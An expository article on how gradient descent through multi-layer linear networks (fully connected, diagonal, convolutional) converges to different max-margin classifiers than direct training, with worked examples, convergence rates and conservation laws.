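# How gradient descent on multi-layer linear networks differs from training the linear classifier directly

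## The same classifier trained in two ways

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. An input x is a list of d numbers, and the classifier has one weight for each. The list of weights, β, is the predictor. The sign of the sum ⟨β, x⟩ = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d gives the label, +1 or −1. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both produce classifiers of this kind. Training finds a good β from labelled examples. The obvious method is gradient descent on β itself, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers a measure of error fastest.

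A less obvious way is to train the classifier as a neural network. A neural network has several layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, normally with a nonlinear function applied between layers. Without the nonlinear functions, the network is a linear map, and its predictor β is a product of the layers' weights. Gradient descent adjusts these weights and so changes β only indirectly.

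A multi-layer linear network is no more expressive than an ordinary linear model, but theorists study it because it shares several awkward features of real networks and can still be analyzed. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), a survey of the squared-loss case, lists three of these features: a non-convex loss, more parameters than the task needs, and nonlinear training dynamics. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a larger puzzle about deep learning in general. Practical networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. Most of those settings would do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training tends to end at one that does well. A preference like this, which comes from the training procedure and not from the loss, is called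 implicit bias.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared gradient descent on the weights β of a linear classifier with gradient descent on the layers of networks that compute the same set of linear functions. The two procedures end at the same classifier or at quite different ones, depending on how the layers connect.

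### Data, losses and descent

The training set consists of N inputs x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, each +1 or −1. The score of point n is yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩, which is positive exactly when β labels the point correctly. The data are linearly separable if some β gives every point a positive score. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, remarks that almost any finite data set is linearly separable in very high-dimensional spaces. If one β separates the data, so does every β close enough to it, so in two or more dimensions there are infinitely many separating directions.

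These classifiers have no intercept, so their boundary always passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds an intercept. However, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the intercept then counts towards the length of β, whereas the standard support vector machine excludes the intercept from that length.

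The loss turns scores into a number to minimise. For a point with score m, two losses matter here:

exponential loss: ℓ(m) = exp(−m)

logistic loss: ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The exponential loss penalizes mistakes much more heavily than the logistic loss. At a score of −3, the exponential loss is about 20 and the logistic loss about 3. The two are nearly equal for points well on the correct side, with values of 0.00674 and 0.00672 at a score of 5. Late in training on separable data, all scores are large, so in most of the theory the two losses have the same long-run behaviour. Gunasekar and colleagues prove their theorems for the exponential loss and expect them to carry over to the logistic loss.

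Gradient descent with step size η replaces β with β − η∇ℒ(β) at each step, where ℒ is the total loss over the training set and ∇ℒ is its gradient. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which β follows the differential equation dβ/dt = −∇ℒ(β). Many theorems are about gradient flow because it is easier to analyse.

### Three ways to factor a predictor

Direct training minimises the loss over the predictor:

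minimise ℒ(β) = Σₙ ℓ(yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩) over all β in ℝ^d.

Factorised training minimises the same loss over layer parameters w = (w₁, …, w_L), where L is the depth and a fixed map P multiplies the layers together into a predictor:

minimise ℒ(P(w)) = Σₙ ℓ(yₙ⟨P(w), xₙ⟩) over all w.

The choice of P is the architecture. In a fully connected linear network each layer is an unrestricted matrix. The first has d rows, the last has a single column, neighbouring sizes match, and

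β = w₁w₂⋯w_L.

In a diagonal linear network every unit connects to just one unit of the layer before, so each w_l is a vector of length d and the layers multiply entry by entry:

β = w₁ ∘ w₂ ∘ ⋯ ∘ w_L, or βᵢ = w₁ᵢw₂ᵢ⋯w_Lᵢ in coordinate i.

Diagonal networks are toy models, useful because each coordinate of β has its own parameters. Much of the literature uses a second form of them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied depth 2 with squared loss and noted that if a coordinate's two weights start with equal magnitude, they keep equal magnitude throughout training and never change sign. One shared vector w can therefore stand for both layers. But β = w ∘ w has no negative entries, so they doubled the network and took a difference, β = w₊² − w₋², with the squares taken entry by entry. This form can represent every linear predictor.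 It also allows training to start at β = 0 with nonzero weights, by setting w₊ = w₋, whereas gradient flow would be stuck if all the weights started at zero. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, use the version for general depth, β = w₊^L − w₋^L, with the exponential loss. More recently, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026), which treats regression, first analyses a network whose weights start positive and stay positive, then uses a difference of two factorisations to cover predictors with negative entries.

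A convolutional linear network slides a filter along its input. Write h₀ = x for the input and number the entries from 0 to d − 1. Each layer before the last computes

h_l[i] = (1/√d) Σₖ w_l[k] · h_{l−1}[(i + k) mod d],

where k runs from 0 to d − 1 and "mod d" makes the filter wrap around from the end of the list to the beginning. The last layer is an ordinary weighted sum with weights w_L. At depth 2 and d = 2, with filter u and final weights v, the predictor comes out as

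β = ((u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)/√2, (u₂v₁ + u₁v₂)/√2).

The filters here are as long as the input. Practical convolutional networks use much shorter filters, and Gunasekar and colleagues warn that the shorter length can change the outcome.

All these maps are homogeneous: multiplying every parameter by a constant c multiplies β by c^L. Direct training is the case L = 1.

### Same predictors, same best loss

Each architecture can produce any β. The diagonal network in product form does so when its first layer is β and all its other layers are filled with ones. The fully connected network does so when w₁ has β in its first column and zeros elsewhere, and each later matrix has a single 1, in its top left corner. In the convolutional network, if each filter has √d as its first entry and zeros after it, every convolution returns its input unchanged, so the final weights can equal β. The factorised and direct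 problems therefore range over the same predictors and can reach the same loss values.

The infimum of the loss is zero in both cases. If β separates the data, multiplying it by c > 0 multiplies all scores by c, and as c grows, every term of the loss shrinks towards zero, and so does their sum. No finite β reaches zero, because exp(−m) and log(1 + exp(−m)) are positive at every finite m.

For the total loss to approach zero, each point's score must grow without bound. A score can be no larger than the length of β times the length of xₙ, so the length of β must also grow without bound. The layers' weights cannot all stay bounded either, because their product would then be bounded.

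Whether gradient descent does drive the loss to zero is a separate matter, and here the two problems already part company. In the direct problem it does, given a small enough step size. Soudry and colleagues prove it with a short argument. Let β* be any separating predictor. The inner product of β* with the gradient is

⟨β*, ∇ℒ(β)⟩ = Σₙ ℓ′(yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩) · yₙ⟨β*, xₙ⟩.

The slope ℓ′ is always negative and the scores under β* are all positive, so the sum is negative and the gradient cannot vanish at any finite β. In the factorised problem the gradient can vanish, because by the chain rule it is the gradient above multiplied by the derivative of P, which can be zero. This derivative is zero, for example, when a network with two or more layers starts with all weights at zero, so training never begins. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero and ask where β goes if it does. *A Unifying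 View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) replaces this assumption, for several architectures, with conditions on the initial weights that one can check before training.

The vector β grows forever, so we study the limit of β/‖β‖ instead. If that limit exists, β converges in direction. The direction alone determines the classifier's decisions, because doubling β doubles every sum ⟨β, x⟩ and changes no label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with regression under squared loss, which has finite solutions for training to reach, whereas separable classification has only an asymptotic direction. Results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

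### Margins in two norms

Infinitely many directions separate the data. The usual way to rank them is by margin, which is the smallest score over the training set when β has a fixed norm. The norm must be fixed because scaling β up raises every score. The training points with the smallest score are the support vectors.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, ‖β‖₂ = √(β₁² + … + β_d²), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values, ‖β‖₁ = |β₁| + … + |β_d|. The ℓ2 margin is the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the closest training point. The ℓ1 margin is also a distance from the boundary to the closest training point, but it measures a displacement by its largest coordinate in absolute value. Rosset and colleagues take these geometric interpretations from a theorem of Mangasarian.

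A predictor with norm 1 and margin γ becomes, on division by γ, a predictor with norm 1/γ and smallest score exactly 1. Finding the largest margin is therefore the same as solving

minimise ‖β‖ subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

The direction of the solution is the max-margin classifier for the given norm. With the ℓ2 norm, this is the hard-margin support vector machine classifier, and Soudry and colleagues proved that direct training converges to this direction. With the ℓ1 norm, the classifier tends to be sparse, with many weights equal to zero.

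### One training point, three answers

A single training point is enough to show that the architectures can learn different classifiers. Let x = (1, 2) with label +1. A predictor β separates this data set whenever β₁ + 2β₂ is positive, which is true on half the plane, and the exponential loss is exp(−(β₁ + 2β₂)). The next table gives the direction β converges to when trained indefinitely from a generic initialisation, and that direction's margin in each norm. The two layers of the depth-2 diagonal network are u and v.

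| Training | Predictor | Limiting direction | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | β | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Fully connected, depth 2 | w₁w₂ | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Diagonal, depth 2 | (u₁v₁, u₂v₂) | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Convolutional, depth 2 | ((u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)/√2, (u₂v₁ + u₁v₂)/√2) | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.50 |

Direct training and the fully connected network both reach the largest possible ℓ2 margin. The diagonal network reaches a smaller ℓ2 margin but the largest possible ℓ1 margin, and it gives the first input coordinate zero weight. The convolutional network's solution is optimal for a third norm, which involves the frequencies in β, but not for ℓ1 or ℓ2.

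The point (1, 2) comes from a squared-loss experiment by Yun and colleagues, where its target value was 1. In that experiment, the smallest exact solutions in the three norms are (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33), which lie along the directions in the table. Their classification theorems, which are for the exponential loss, cover all the depth-2 networks in the table.

"Generic" excludes some starting weights. If both weights of the diagonal network's second coordinate start at exactly zero, neither ever moves, β₂ stays at zero, and training can only end in direction (1, 0), which also classifies the training point correctly. Yun and colleagues show that this cannot happen if, in each coordinate, the first layer's weight starts larger in magnitude than the second layer's. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the first at random satisfies this condition with probability 1. For the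 convolutional network, the same comparison applies to the frequency components of the weights.

All three classifiers label the training point correctly, and each can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, but they label some other inputs differently. For the input (3, −1), the directly trained classifier computes the sum 3 − 2 = 1 and gives the label +1. The convolutional network also gives +1, but the diagonal network gives −1. For (3, −2), the directly trained classifier switches to −1, and only the convolutional network gives +1.

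## Direct training and the slow approach to the maximum margin

With the single training point (1, 2), direct training had to end in direction (1, 2), because every gradient step was a multiple of that point. With several points, each step is a weighted sum of them, and the weights change during training, so the final direction depends on which points keep their weight.

It helps to fold the labels into the inputs. Write zₙ = yₙxₙ for the signed version of point n. Its score is then ⟨β, zₙ⟩. For the exponential loss, one step of gradient descent adds

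η Σₙ exp(−⟨β, zₙ⟩) zₙ

to β. Each signed point pulls β towards itself, and the pull shrinks exponentially as the point's score rises.

### Why the lowest scores decide the direction

The proof sketch in Soudry and colleagues starts by supposing that β converges to some direction β∞, so that β(t) = g(t)β∞ + ρ(t), where g(t) grows without bound and ρ(t) becomes negligible beside it. The pull of point n is then

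exp(−g(t)⟨β∞, zₙ⟩) · exp(−⟨ρ(t), zₙ⟩).

The first factor determines which points still affect the gradient as β grows. Suppose two points have scores 5 and 6. The second has 0.37 times as much weight in the gradient as the first. When β has grown tenfold in the same direction, the scores are 50 and 60, and the second point has only 0.00005 times as much weight. Eventually, only the support vectors, which share the lowest score, have a meaningful effect.

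Since β is the sum of its starting value and all the steps so far, and since it grows forever, the start and the early steps wash out. The limiting direction must be a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. Let β̂ be the vector in that direction whose lowest score is exactly 1. Then β̂ = Σₙ αₙzₙ, and for each n

either αₙ ≥ 0 and ⟨β̂, zₙ⟩ = 1, or αₙ = 0 and ⟨β̂, zₙ⟩ > 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, of the hard-margin support vector machine. In general a point can meet the KKT conditions without being an optimum. Here it cannot. If v is any vector whose scores are all at least 1, then

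⟨β̂, v⟩ = Σₙ αₙ⟨zₙ, v⟩ ≥ Σₙ αₙ = Σₙ αₙ⟨zₙ, β̂⟩ = ‖β̂‖₂².

The left side is at most ‖β̂‖₂‖v‖₂, so v is at least as long as β̂.

The full theorem does not need to suppose that a limiting direction exists. It assumes separable data and a positive, smooth loss that decreases to zero. It also assumes that for large scores m the slope −ℓ′(m) is e^(−m) up to a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially. The logistic and exponential losses both qualify. The step size must stay below a limit set by the curvature of the loss; for the exponential loss, whose curvature has no upper bound, a step size below 1/ℒ(β(0)) is enough. Then from any starting point, after t steps,

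β(t) = β̂ ln t + ρ(t),

and for almost every data set ρ(t) stays bounded.

The weights grow logarithmically because that growth rate matches the size of the gradient. At β̂ ln t, each support vector has score ln t, so its contribution to the gradient is proportional to exp(−ln t) = 1/t. The growth rate of β̂ ln t is β̂/t. The two cancel, and the proof shows that the remaining changes add up to a finite amount.

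The exceptional data sets are those in which some support vector has αₙ = 0. For example, with signed points (1, 0) and (1, 1), β̂ = (1, 0) gives both points a score of 1, but β̂ equals the first point, so α₂ = 0. The second point still contributes to the gradient and makes β₂ grow like ln ln t. This is negligible compared with the ln t growth of β₁, so the limiting direction is still that of β̂.

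Whether gradient descent reaches the maximum margin depends on how quickly the tail of the loss decays. If the slope of the loss fell like 1/m³ instead of exponentially, a point with twice the lowest score would keep one eighth of the lowest-scoring point's pull however long β became, so the other points would never stop affecting β's direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin, but a broad family of tails lighter than any polynomial does, provided that β and the gradient converge in direction. The hinge loss, which the support vector machine uses, does not lead to the maximum margin without a norm penalty, because gradient descent typically stops at a finite solution that depends on the starting point.

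### Two points, solved exactly

Take the signed points (1, 2) and (1, −1), the total exponential loss and gradient flow. The two constraints are β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1 and β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets both is β̂ = (1, 0), and it is ⅓(1, 2) + ⅔(1, −1), so both points are support vectors. Gradient flow obeys

dβ/dt = exp(−β₁ − 2β₂) (1, 2) + exp(−β₁ + β₂) (1, −1).

Try β = (ln t)(1, 0) + c with c constant. The left side is (1, 0)/t. The right side matches it if exp(−c₁ − 2c₂) = ⅓ and exp(−c₁ + c₂) = ⅔, which gives c₁ + 2c₂ = ln 3 and c₁ − c₂ = ln 1.5. So

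β(t) = (ln t)(1, 0) + (0.637, 0.231)

is an exact solution, and its loss is 1/(3t) + 2/(3t) = 1/t. The largest possible ℓ2 margin is 1.

| Loss | Length of β | Angle to the max-margin direction | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 19.95° | 0.599 |
| 10⁻³ | 7.55 | 1.75° | 0.969 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14.45 | 0.92° | 0.984 |
| 10⁻¹² | 28.27 | 0.47° | 0.992 |

The offset (0.637, 0.231) remains throughout training and only becomes small relative to ln t, so the angle shrinks no faster than 1/ln t. The loss would have to fall to about 10⁻⁵⁷ for the angle to come within 0.1°. In double-precision arithmetic, β would stop changing long before then, because rounding would erase updates below about 10⁻¹⁵.

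Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost all data sets whose support vectors span the data, ρ(t) converges to an offset determined by the multipliers αₙ and the step size. Every run on these two points therefore eventually follows the same solution, so changing the starting point does not help.

### Rates, and what larger steps gain

The example is typical. For almost every data set, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between β/‖β‖₂ and the max-margin direction falls like 1/ln t, so halving the angle between them requires squaring the number of steps. The gap between the current margin and the best one also falls like 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues construct a case that attains these rates, so no better general bound is possible for fixed small steps.

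If the max-margin classifier gets a validation point wrong, that point's score is roughly a negative constant times ln t, and its logistic loss grows in proportion to ln t. The total validation loss therefore eventually rises, even if the classifier's margin is still improving and it is making fewer mistakes. For this reason, Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error rate rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

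Nacson and colleagues find that, with fixed step sizes, the exponential tail gives the best convergence rate for the margin among a large family of loss tails. They say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

Changing the step sizes works much better. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) explain why in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* by following the weights of the training points instead of β. For the exponential loss, dividing the pulls by their sum gives weights qₙ that add up to 1. The negative gradient points along Σₙ qₙzₙ, a weighted average of the signed points. With suitable step sizes, this average never gets longer, and it approaches the shortest average that any such weights can give. That shortest vector points in the max-margin direction, and its length is the maximum margin. In the two-point example, the possible averages form the vertical segment from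 (1, 2) to (1, −1), and the point on it nearest the origin is (1, 0).

Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the sum of step size times current loss over all steps so far. If the step size is fixed and the loss falls like 1/t, this sum grows only like ln t. Dividing each step size by the current loss makes the sum grow like t.

Nacson and colleagues had already tried a version with shrinking steps, which divides the gradient by the loss ℒ and multiplies it by 1/√(t + 1). (Dividing by the gradient's length is nearly equivalent, because when the inputs have length at most 1, the gradient's length lies between γℒ and ℒ, where γ is the maximum margin.) The gap between their margin and the maximum falls like ln t/√t. Ji and Telgarsky keep the scaled steps from shrinking and get a rate of (ln N)/t, where N is the number of training points. For accelerated gradient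 descent, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites a rate of ln t/t². With all constants set to 1, the rates compare as follows.

| Steps | Margin gap | At t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/ln t | 0.07 |
| Divided by the loss, then shrinking | ln t/√t | 0.014 |
| Divided by the loss | 1/t | 10⁻⁶ |
| Accelerated | ln t/t² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A 2024 scheme with exponentially adaptive steps is faster still. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes its rate as linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. All of these methods converge to the same ℓ2 max-margin classifier and differ only in speed.

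### Data that no classifier separates

Often no linear classifier can classify every point in a real dataset correctly. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that gradient descent does two things at once on such data, which they first split into two parts. A point belongs to the separable part if some predictor gives it a positive score without giving any other point a negative one. Any predictor that classifies one of the remaining points correctly misclassifies another.

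The loss of the conflicting points has a unique finite minimiser v̄ on the subspace they span, and the component of β in that subspace converges to v̄. The perpendicular component grows like ln t, and its direction approaches ū, the maximum-margin direction for the separable part among directions perpendicular to all the conflicting points. β therefore follows the ray v̄ + rū.

Consider the signed points (1, 3), (0, 1) and (0, −2) with the exponential loss. The last two conflict, and their combined loss, exp(−β₂) + exp(2β₂), is smallest at β₂ ≈ −0.231. The first point is separable. By itself it would send β in direction (1, 3), but the other two keep β₂ bounded while β₁ grows like ln t, so the limiting direction is (1, 0).

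If every point belongs to the conflicting part, β converges to a finite optimum, as in ordinary statistics. If none does, v̄ is zero and the result reduces to the separable theorem. In the mixed case, with step sizes 1/√(t + 1), Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared error in v̄ by a multiple of (ln t)²/√t and the squared error in direction by a multiple of ln ln t/ln t, so the finite part converges long before the direction does. They also show that β stays close to the best predictor of the same length, so stopping early acts much like a limit on ‖β‖₂.

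### The first part of training

The slow rates in the asymptotic theorem apply only to the end of training. In the two-point example, most of the turning toward the max-margin direction happens early. The first step from β = 0 points along (1, 2) + (1, −1) = (2, 1), about 27° from that direction, and by the time the loss falls to 10⁻³, the angle is less than 2°.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves bounds for this early phase, measuring alignment by the cosine of the angle between β and the max-margin direction. The cosine rises to any chosen level below a threshold set by the data. If the angle starts above 90°, it first falls below 90° in a time that depends on the data and the starting point but not on the chosen level. For inputs of length at most 1, the threshold is at least the margin γ, and it approaches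 √γ when the average signed point has a margin near 1. The proof covers both losses, for gradient flow and for gradient descent with small steps.

This alignment is weak, since a cosine of √γ is still an angle of 63° when γ = 0.2. The upper bound on 1 minus the cosine falls like a constant minus a multiple of ln ln t, and Bao proves a lower bound of the same form. The constants can make the guaranteed time impractically long. For a margin of 0.5 and an average signed point with margin 0.8, the explicit formula in the proof gives more than exp(10⁴³) units of time to go from a right angle to a cosine of 0.5.

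Gradient descent aligns much faster in Bao's simulations. On two-dimensional data sets of 50 points with margin 0.1, it needed 39 steps to reach a cosine of √γ and 195 to reach 0.999. With margin 0.5, it needed 20 and 115. These runs started very close to zero and used a step size of 1/1024, so β moved at most about 0.2 in 195 steps. When β is that short, all the points still have almost equal weight in the gradient. The fast alignment must therefore come mostly from the average signed point already lying near the max-margin direction, not from the support vectors dominating the gradient.

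### Starting far from zero

A large initial β cannot change the direction to which direct training converges, but it can change the path and greatly delay convergence. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) studies logistic regression that starts near Ru₀, where u₀ is a fixed vector and R is large. The motivating case is a model that has already trained for a long time on another task.

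β/R provably follows a path of finitely many straight segments, in two stages. In the first, every misclassified point contributes to the gradient with nearly constant weight, because the slope of the logistic loss is close to −1 at very negative scores. This stage ends when no score is negative. In the second, only the points tied for the lowest score affect the path, and β moves along their shortest weighted average. After a suitable rescaling of time in each stage, the distance between β/R and the ideal path is at most on the order of 1/√R plus any relative error in the starting point. For small enough steps, the first term improves to ln(2 + R)/R.

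Their rules can be applied to the points (1, 2) and (1, −1). If β starts at (0, R), the scores are 2R and −R. Only the point (1, −1) moves β, so β travels in that direction and reaches (R/2, R/2), where that point's score has risen to zero. This is still the lower score, so β continues along the same line until the scores tie at (R, 0). From there, β moves in the max-margin direction, (1, 0).

The first stage takes time of about R/2, and the rest of the line takes about (e^R)/2. For R = 20, the first stage takes about 10 and the rest about 240 million. At time 11,000 the loss is down to about 0.00005, yet β is near (15, 5), which is 18° from the max-margin direction. The exact solution given earlier is within 1.4° of that direction by then.

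Xiao and Jia show that the detour can also temporarily raise the loss on a separate evaluation set, by an amount proportional to R, even when that loss tends to zero at the start and end of training. In a small constructed example with R = 80, the loss was below 0.002 at the start and end but peaked at 7.71. They also took the max-margin classifier for handwritten 3s and 8s, scaled it up by R, and trained it on 32 images of 5s and 6s. At R = 80, the peak loss on the 3s and 8s, divided by R, was 0.0357, compared with a predicted 0.0356.

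## How layers change each gradient step

Direct training moves β along the negative gradient of the loss. Factorised training moves the layers, and β moves with them. The Jacobian J of the map P links the two motions. It is a matrix with one row for each entry of β and one column for each layer parameter, and it contains the rate at which each entry of β changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the layers is Jᵀ∇ℒ(β), which is also the form Gunasekar and colleagues use for their discrete steps. A small change in w changes β by J times that change, so under gradient flow

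dβ/dt = J (dw/dt) = −J Jᵀ ∇ℒ(β).

The gradient ∇ℒ(β) is the same whether β is trained directly or is a product of ten layers. The only difference is the matrix J Jᵀ that multiplies it. This matrix is the identity in direct training, but in a network it can rescale the gradient and rotate it by up to 90°. The loss still never rises, because it changes at the rate −‖Jᵀ∇ℒ(β)‖₂².

In the depth-2 diagonal network, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the matrix J Jᵀ is diagonal with entries uᵢ² + vᵢ². If βᵢ = 3, for example, the entry is 10 when uᵢ = 3 and vᵢ = 1, but 6 when both are √3. Predicting the next step of β therefore requires knowing how each βᵢ is split between uᵢ and vᵢ.

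### What gradient flow conserves

In the depth-2 diagonal network, duᵢ/dt = −vᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −uᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is entry i of ∇ℒ(β). Both uᵢ² and vᵢ² therefore change at the rate −2uᵢvᵢgᵢ, so their difference stays constant.

The same happens with unrestricted matrices. Let A be the product of the layers up to and including w_l, and b the product of the layers after it, so that β = Ab. Then w_lᵀ(dw_l/dt) and (dw_{l+1}/dt)w_{l+1}ᵀ are both equal to −Aᵀ∇ℒ(β)bᵀ. Adding each to its own transpose shows that w_lᵀw_l and w_{l+1}w_{l+1}ᵀ change at the same rate, so

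w_lᵀw_l − w_{l+1}w_{l+1}ᵀ

never changes. The layers are balanced if this difference is zero for every adjacent pair. In a diagonal network, balance means that a coordinate's weights have the same magnitude in all layers. Layers that start balanced stay balanced.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) traces conservation laws like this one to symmetries of the network. Multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c leaves their product unchanged, so the loss doesn't change in that direction and the gradient has no component along it. The difference between the two layers' squared norms therefore stays constant.

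Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this norm version for nonlinear networks too, and noted that small initial weights make the layers nearly balanced later in training. For example, if a diagonal coordinate starts with u = 0.1 and v = 0, u² − v² stays at 0.01, so when β reaches 1, u² is about 1.005 and v² about 0.995. With finite steps, the law is only approximate. In the depth-2 diagonal network, a step of size η multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ², so small steps slowly reduce any imbalance.

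*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) uses conserved quantities to determine when the product's motion depends only on the product itself and the initial parameters. The depth-2 diagonal network is an easy case. If δᵢ is the constant value of uᵢ² − vᵢ², then (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)² = δᵢ² + 4βᵢ², and

dβᵢ/dt = −√(δᵢ² + 4βᵢ²) gᵢ.

While βᵢ is much smaller than δᵢ, the factor multiplying the gradient is almost constant, and the coordinate moves as it would in direct training with a different step size. The network's geometry dominates only when βᵢ is large compared with δᵢ. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) found a corresponding effect for squared loss in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*. Strong imbalance pushes training towards the kernel regime, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation.

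### The motion of β when layers are balanced

In a balanced fully connected network, J Jᵀ depends only on β. The last layer is a single column, so w_Lw_Lᵀ has rank one, and by the balance equations every earlier layer also has rank one. Each layer stretches a single direction by the same factor σ, and these directions line up from layer to layer, so ‖β‖₂ = σ^L.

A change to the first layer can move β in any direction. A change to any later layer can only lengthen or shorten β, because the first layer's output has just one direction available. Each layer contributes to J Jᵀ with strength σ^(2L−2), which equals ‖β‖₂^(2−2/L). Adding the L contributions gives

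dβ/dt = −‖β‖₂^(2−2/L) [∇ℒ(β) + (L − 1) Π∇ℒ(β)],

where Π projects a vector onto the direction of β. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived this formula from a more general one for networks with several outputs. It scales the whole gradient by ‖β‖₂^(2−2/L) and multiplies the component along β by a further factor of L. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear.

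For a balanced diagonal network, every weight in coordinate i has magnitude |βᵢ|^(1/L). The derivative of βᵢ with respect to each of them has magnitude |βᵢ|^(1−1/L). Squaring this and adding over the L layers gives

dβᵢ/dt = −L|βᵢ|^(2−2/L) gᵢ.

Large coordinates therefore respond more strongly to the gradient than small ones. If two coordinates have equal gradients but one is 1 and the other is 0.01, the larger moves 100 times as fast at depth 2 and about 460 times as fast at depth 3.

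### One step from the same predictor

In the earlier example, the single training point is (1, 2) with label +1. If training has reached β = (3, 1), the score is 5, so the negative gradient is exp(−5)(1, 2) in every case.

For the balanced fully connected network of depth 2, the component of (1, 2) along β is (1.5, 0.5). Adding this component to (1, 2) gives (2.5, 2.5), and multiplying by ‖β‖₂ = √10 gives about (7.9, 7.9). The balanced diagonal network multiplies the first entry of (1, 2) by 2 × 3 = 6 and the second by 2 × 1 = 2, which gives (6, 4).

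| Training | Velocity of β, divided by exp(−5) | Direction | Angle to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 45° |
| Fully connected, depth 2 | (7.9, 7.9) | (1, 1) | 27° |
| Diagonal, depth 2 | (6, 4) | (3, 2) | 15° |

Both networks move β more nearly along its current direction than direct training does, but for different reasons. The fully connected network amplifies the gradient's component along β, which changes only β's length. The perpendicular component turns β, as in direct training, so β turns the same way but more slowly relative to its growth. Once β points along (1, 2), both the fully connected network and direct training keep it there.

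At β = (1, 2), the diagonal network's velocity is proportional to (1, 4), so β keeps turning towards the second axis. If training continues from (3, 1), β₂ stays equal to (β₁/3)², so the limiting direction is (0, 1).

### Acceleration, and whether a penalty could cause it

If training starts near zero, β is roughly the sum of the updates so far. Arora and colleagues therefore interpret the extra weight along β as a kind of momentum, and the factor ‖β‖₂^(2−2/L) as a step size that grows as β moves away from its starting point. They tested whether this speeds up training on a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 gas-sensor inputs. The balanced formula, applied to a single-layer model, closely reproduced the training curves of networks of depth 2 and 3. Hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar curves.

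With the best step size for each model, depth slightly slowed training on squared loss but greatly accelerated it on the fourth power of the error. The proposed explanation involves targets of very different sizes. With the fourth-power loss, the largest target limits the initial step size, so coordinates with small targets learn slowly. β grows as a network fits the large target, which increases the effective step size for the other coordinates. With squared loss, the safe step size does not depend on the targets, so there is less to gain from depth.

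On the fourth-power loss, plain gradient descent on a depth-3 network was also faster than the adaptive step-size methods AdaGrad and AdaDelta were on a single-layer model. But Adam, another adaptive method, was considerably faster on the single-layer model than plain gradient descent was on the network. Adding layers made training with Adam faster still.

Extra layers can also stall training. If every layer starts with σ = 0.1, the factor σ^(2L−2) is 0.01 at depth 2 and 10⁻¹⁴ at depth 8. In the experiments with weights near zero, a depth-4 network needed about 65,000 iterations to make visible progress, and a depth-8 network seemed stuck even after 100,000. Starting the layers near the identity matrix removed the delay. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents inserting linear layers into nonlinear networks as a practical way to speed up their training.

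Depth helps less in separable classification. In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove loss rates for a family of methods that includes ordinary gradient flow. Once the total exponential loss is below 1, the loss at depth L falls as 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)) up to constant factors, compared with 1/t for direct training. At t = 10⁶, the extra logarithmic factor is about 14 at depth 2 and less than 191 at any depth.

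Arora and colleagues proved that at depth 3 or more, no penalty added to the loss can make direct training of β imitate the effect of layers if ∇ℒ is nonzero at β = 0 and continuous nearby. The exponential and logistic losses satisfy both conditions on separable data. Direct training with a penalty always follows the gradient of some function, and the integral of such a gradient around any closed loop is zero, whereas the balanced formula gives a nonzero integral around some closed loop.

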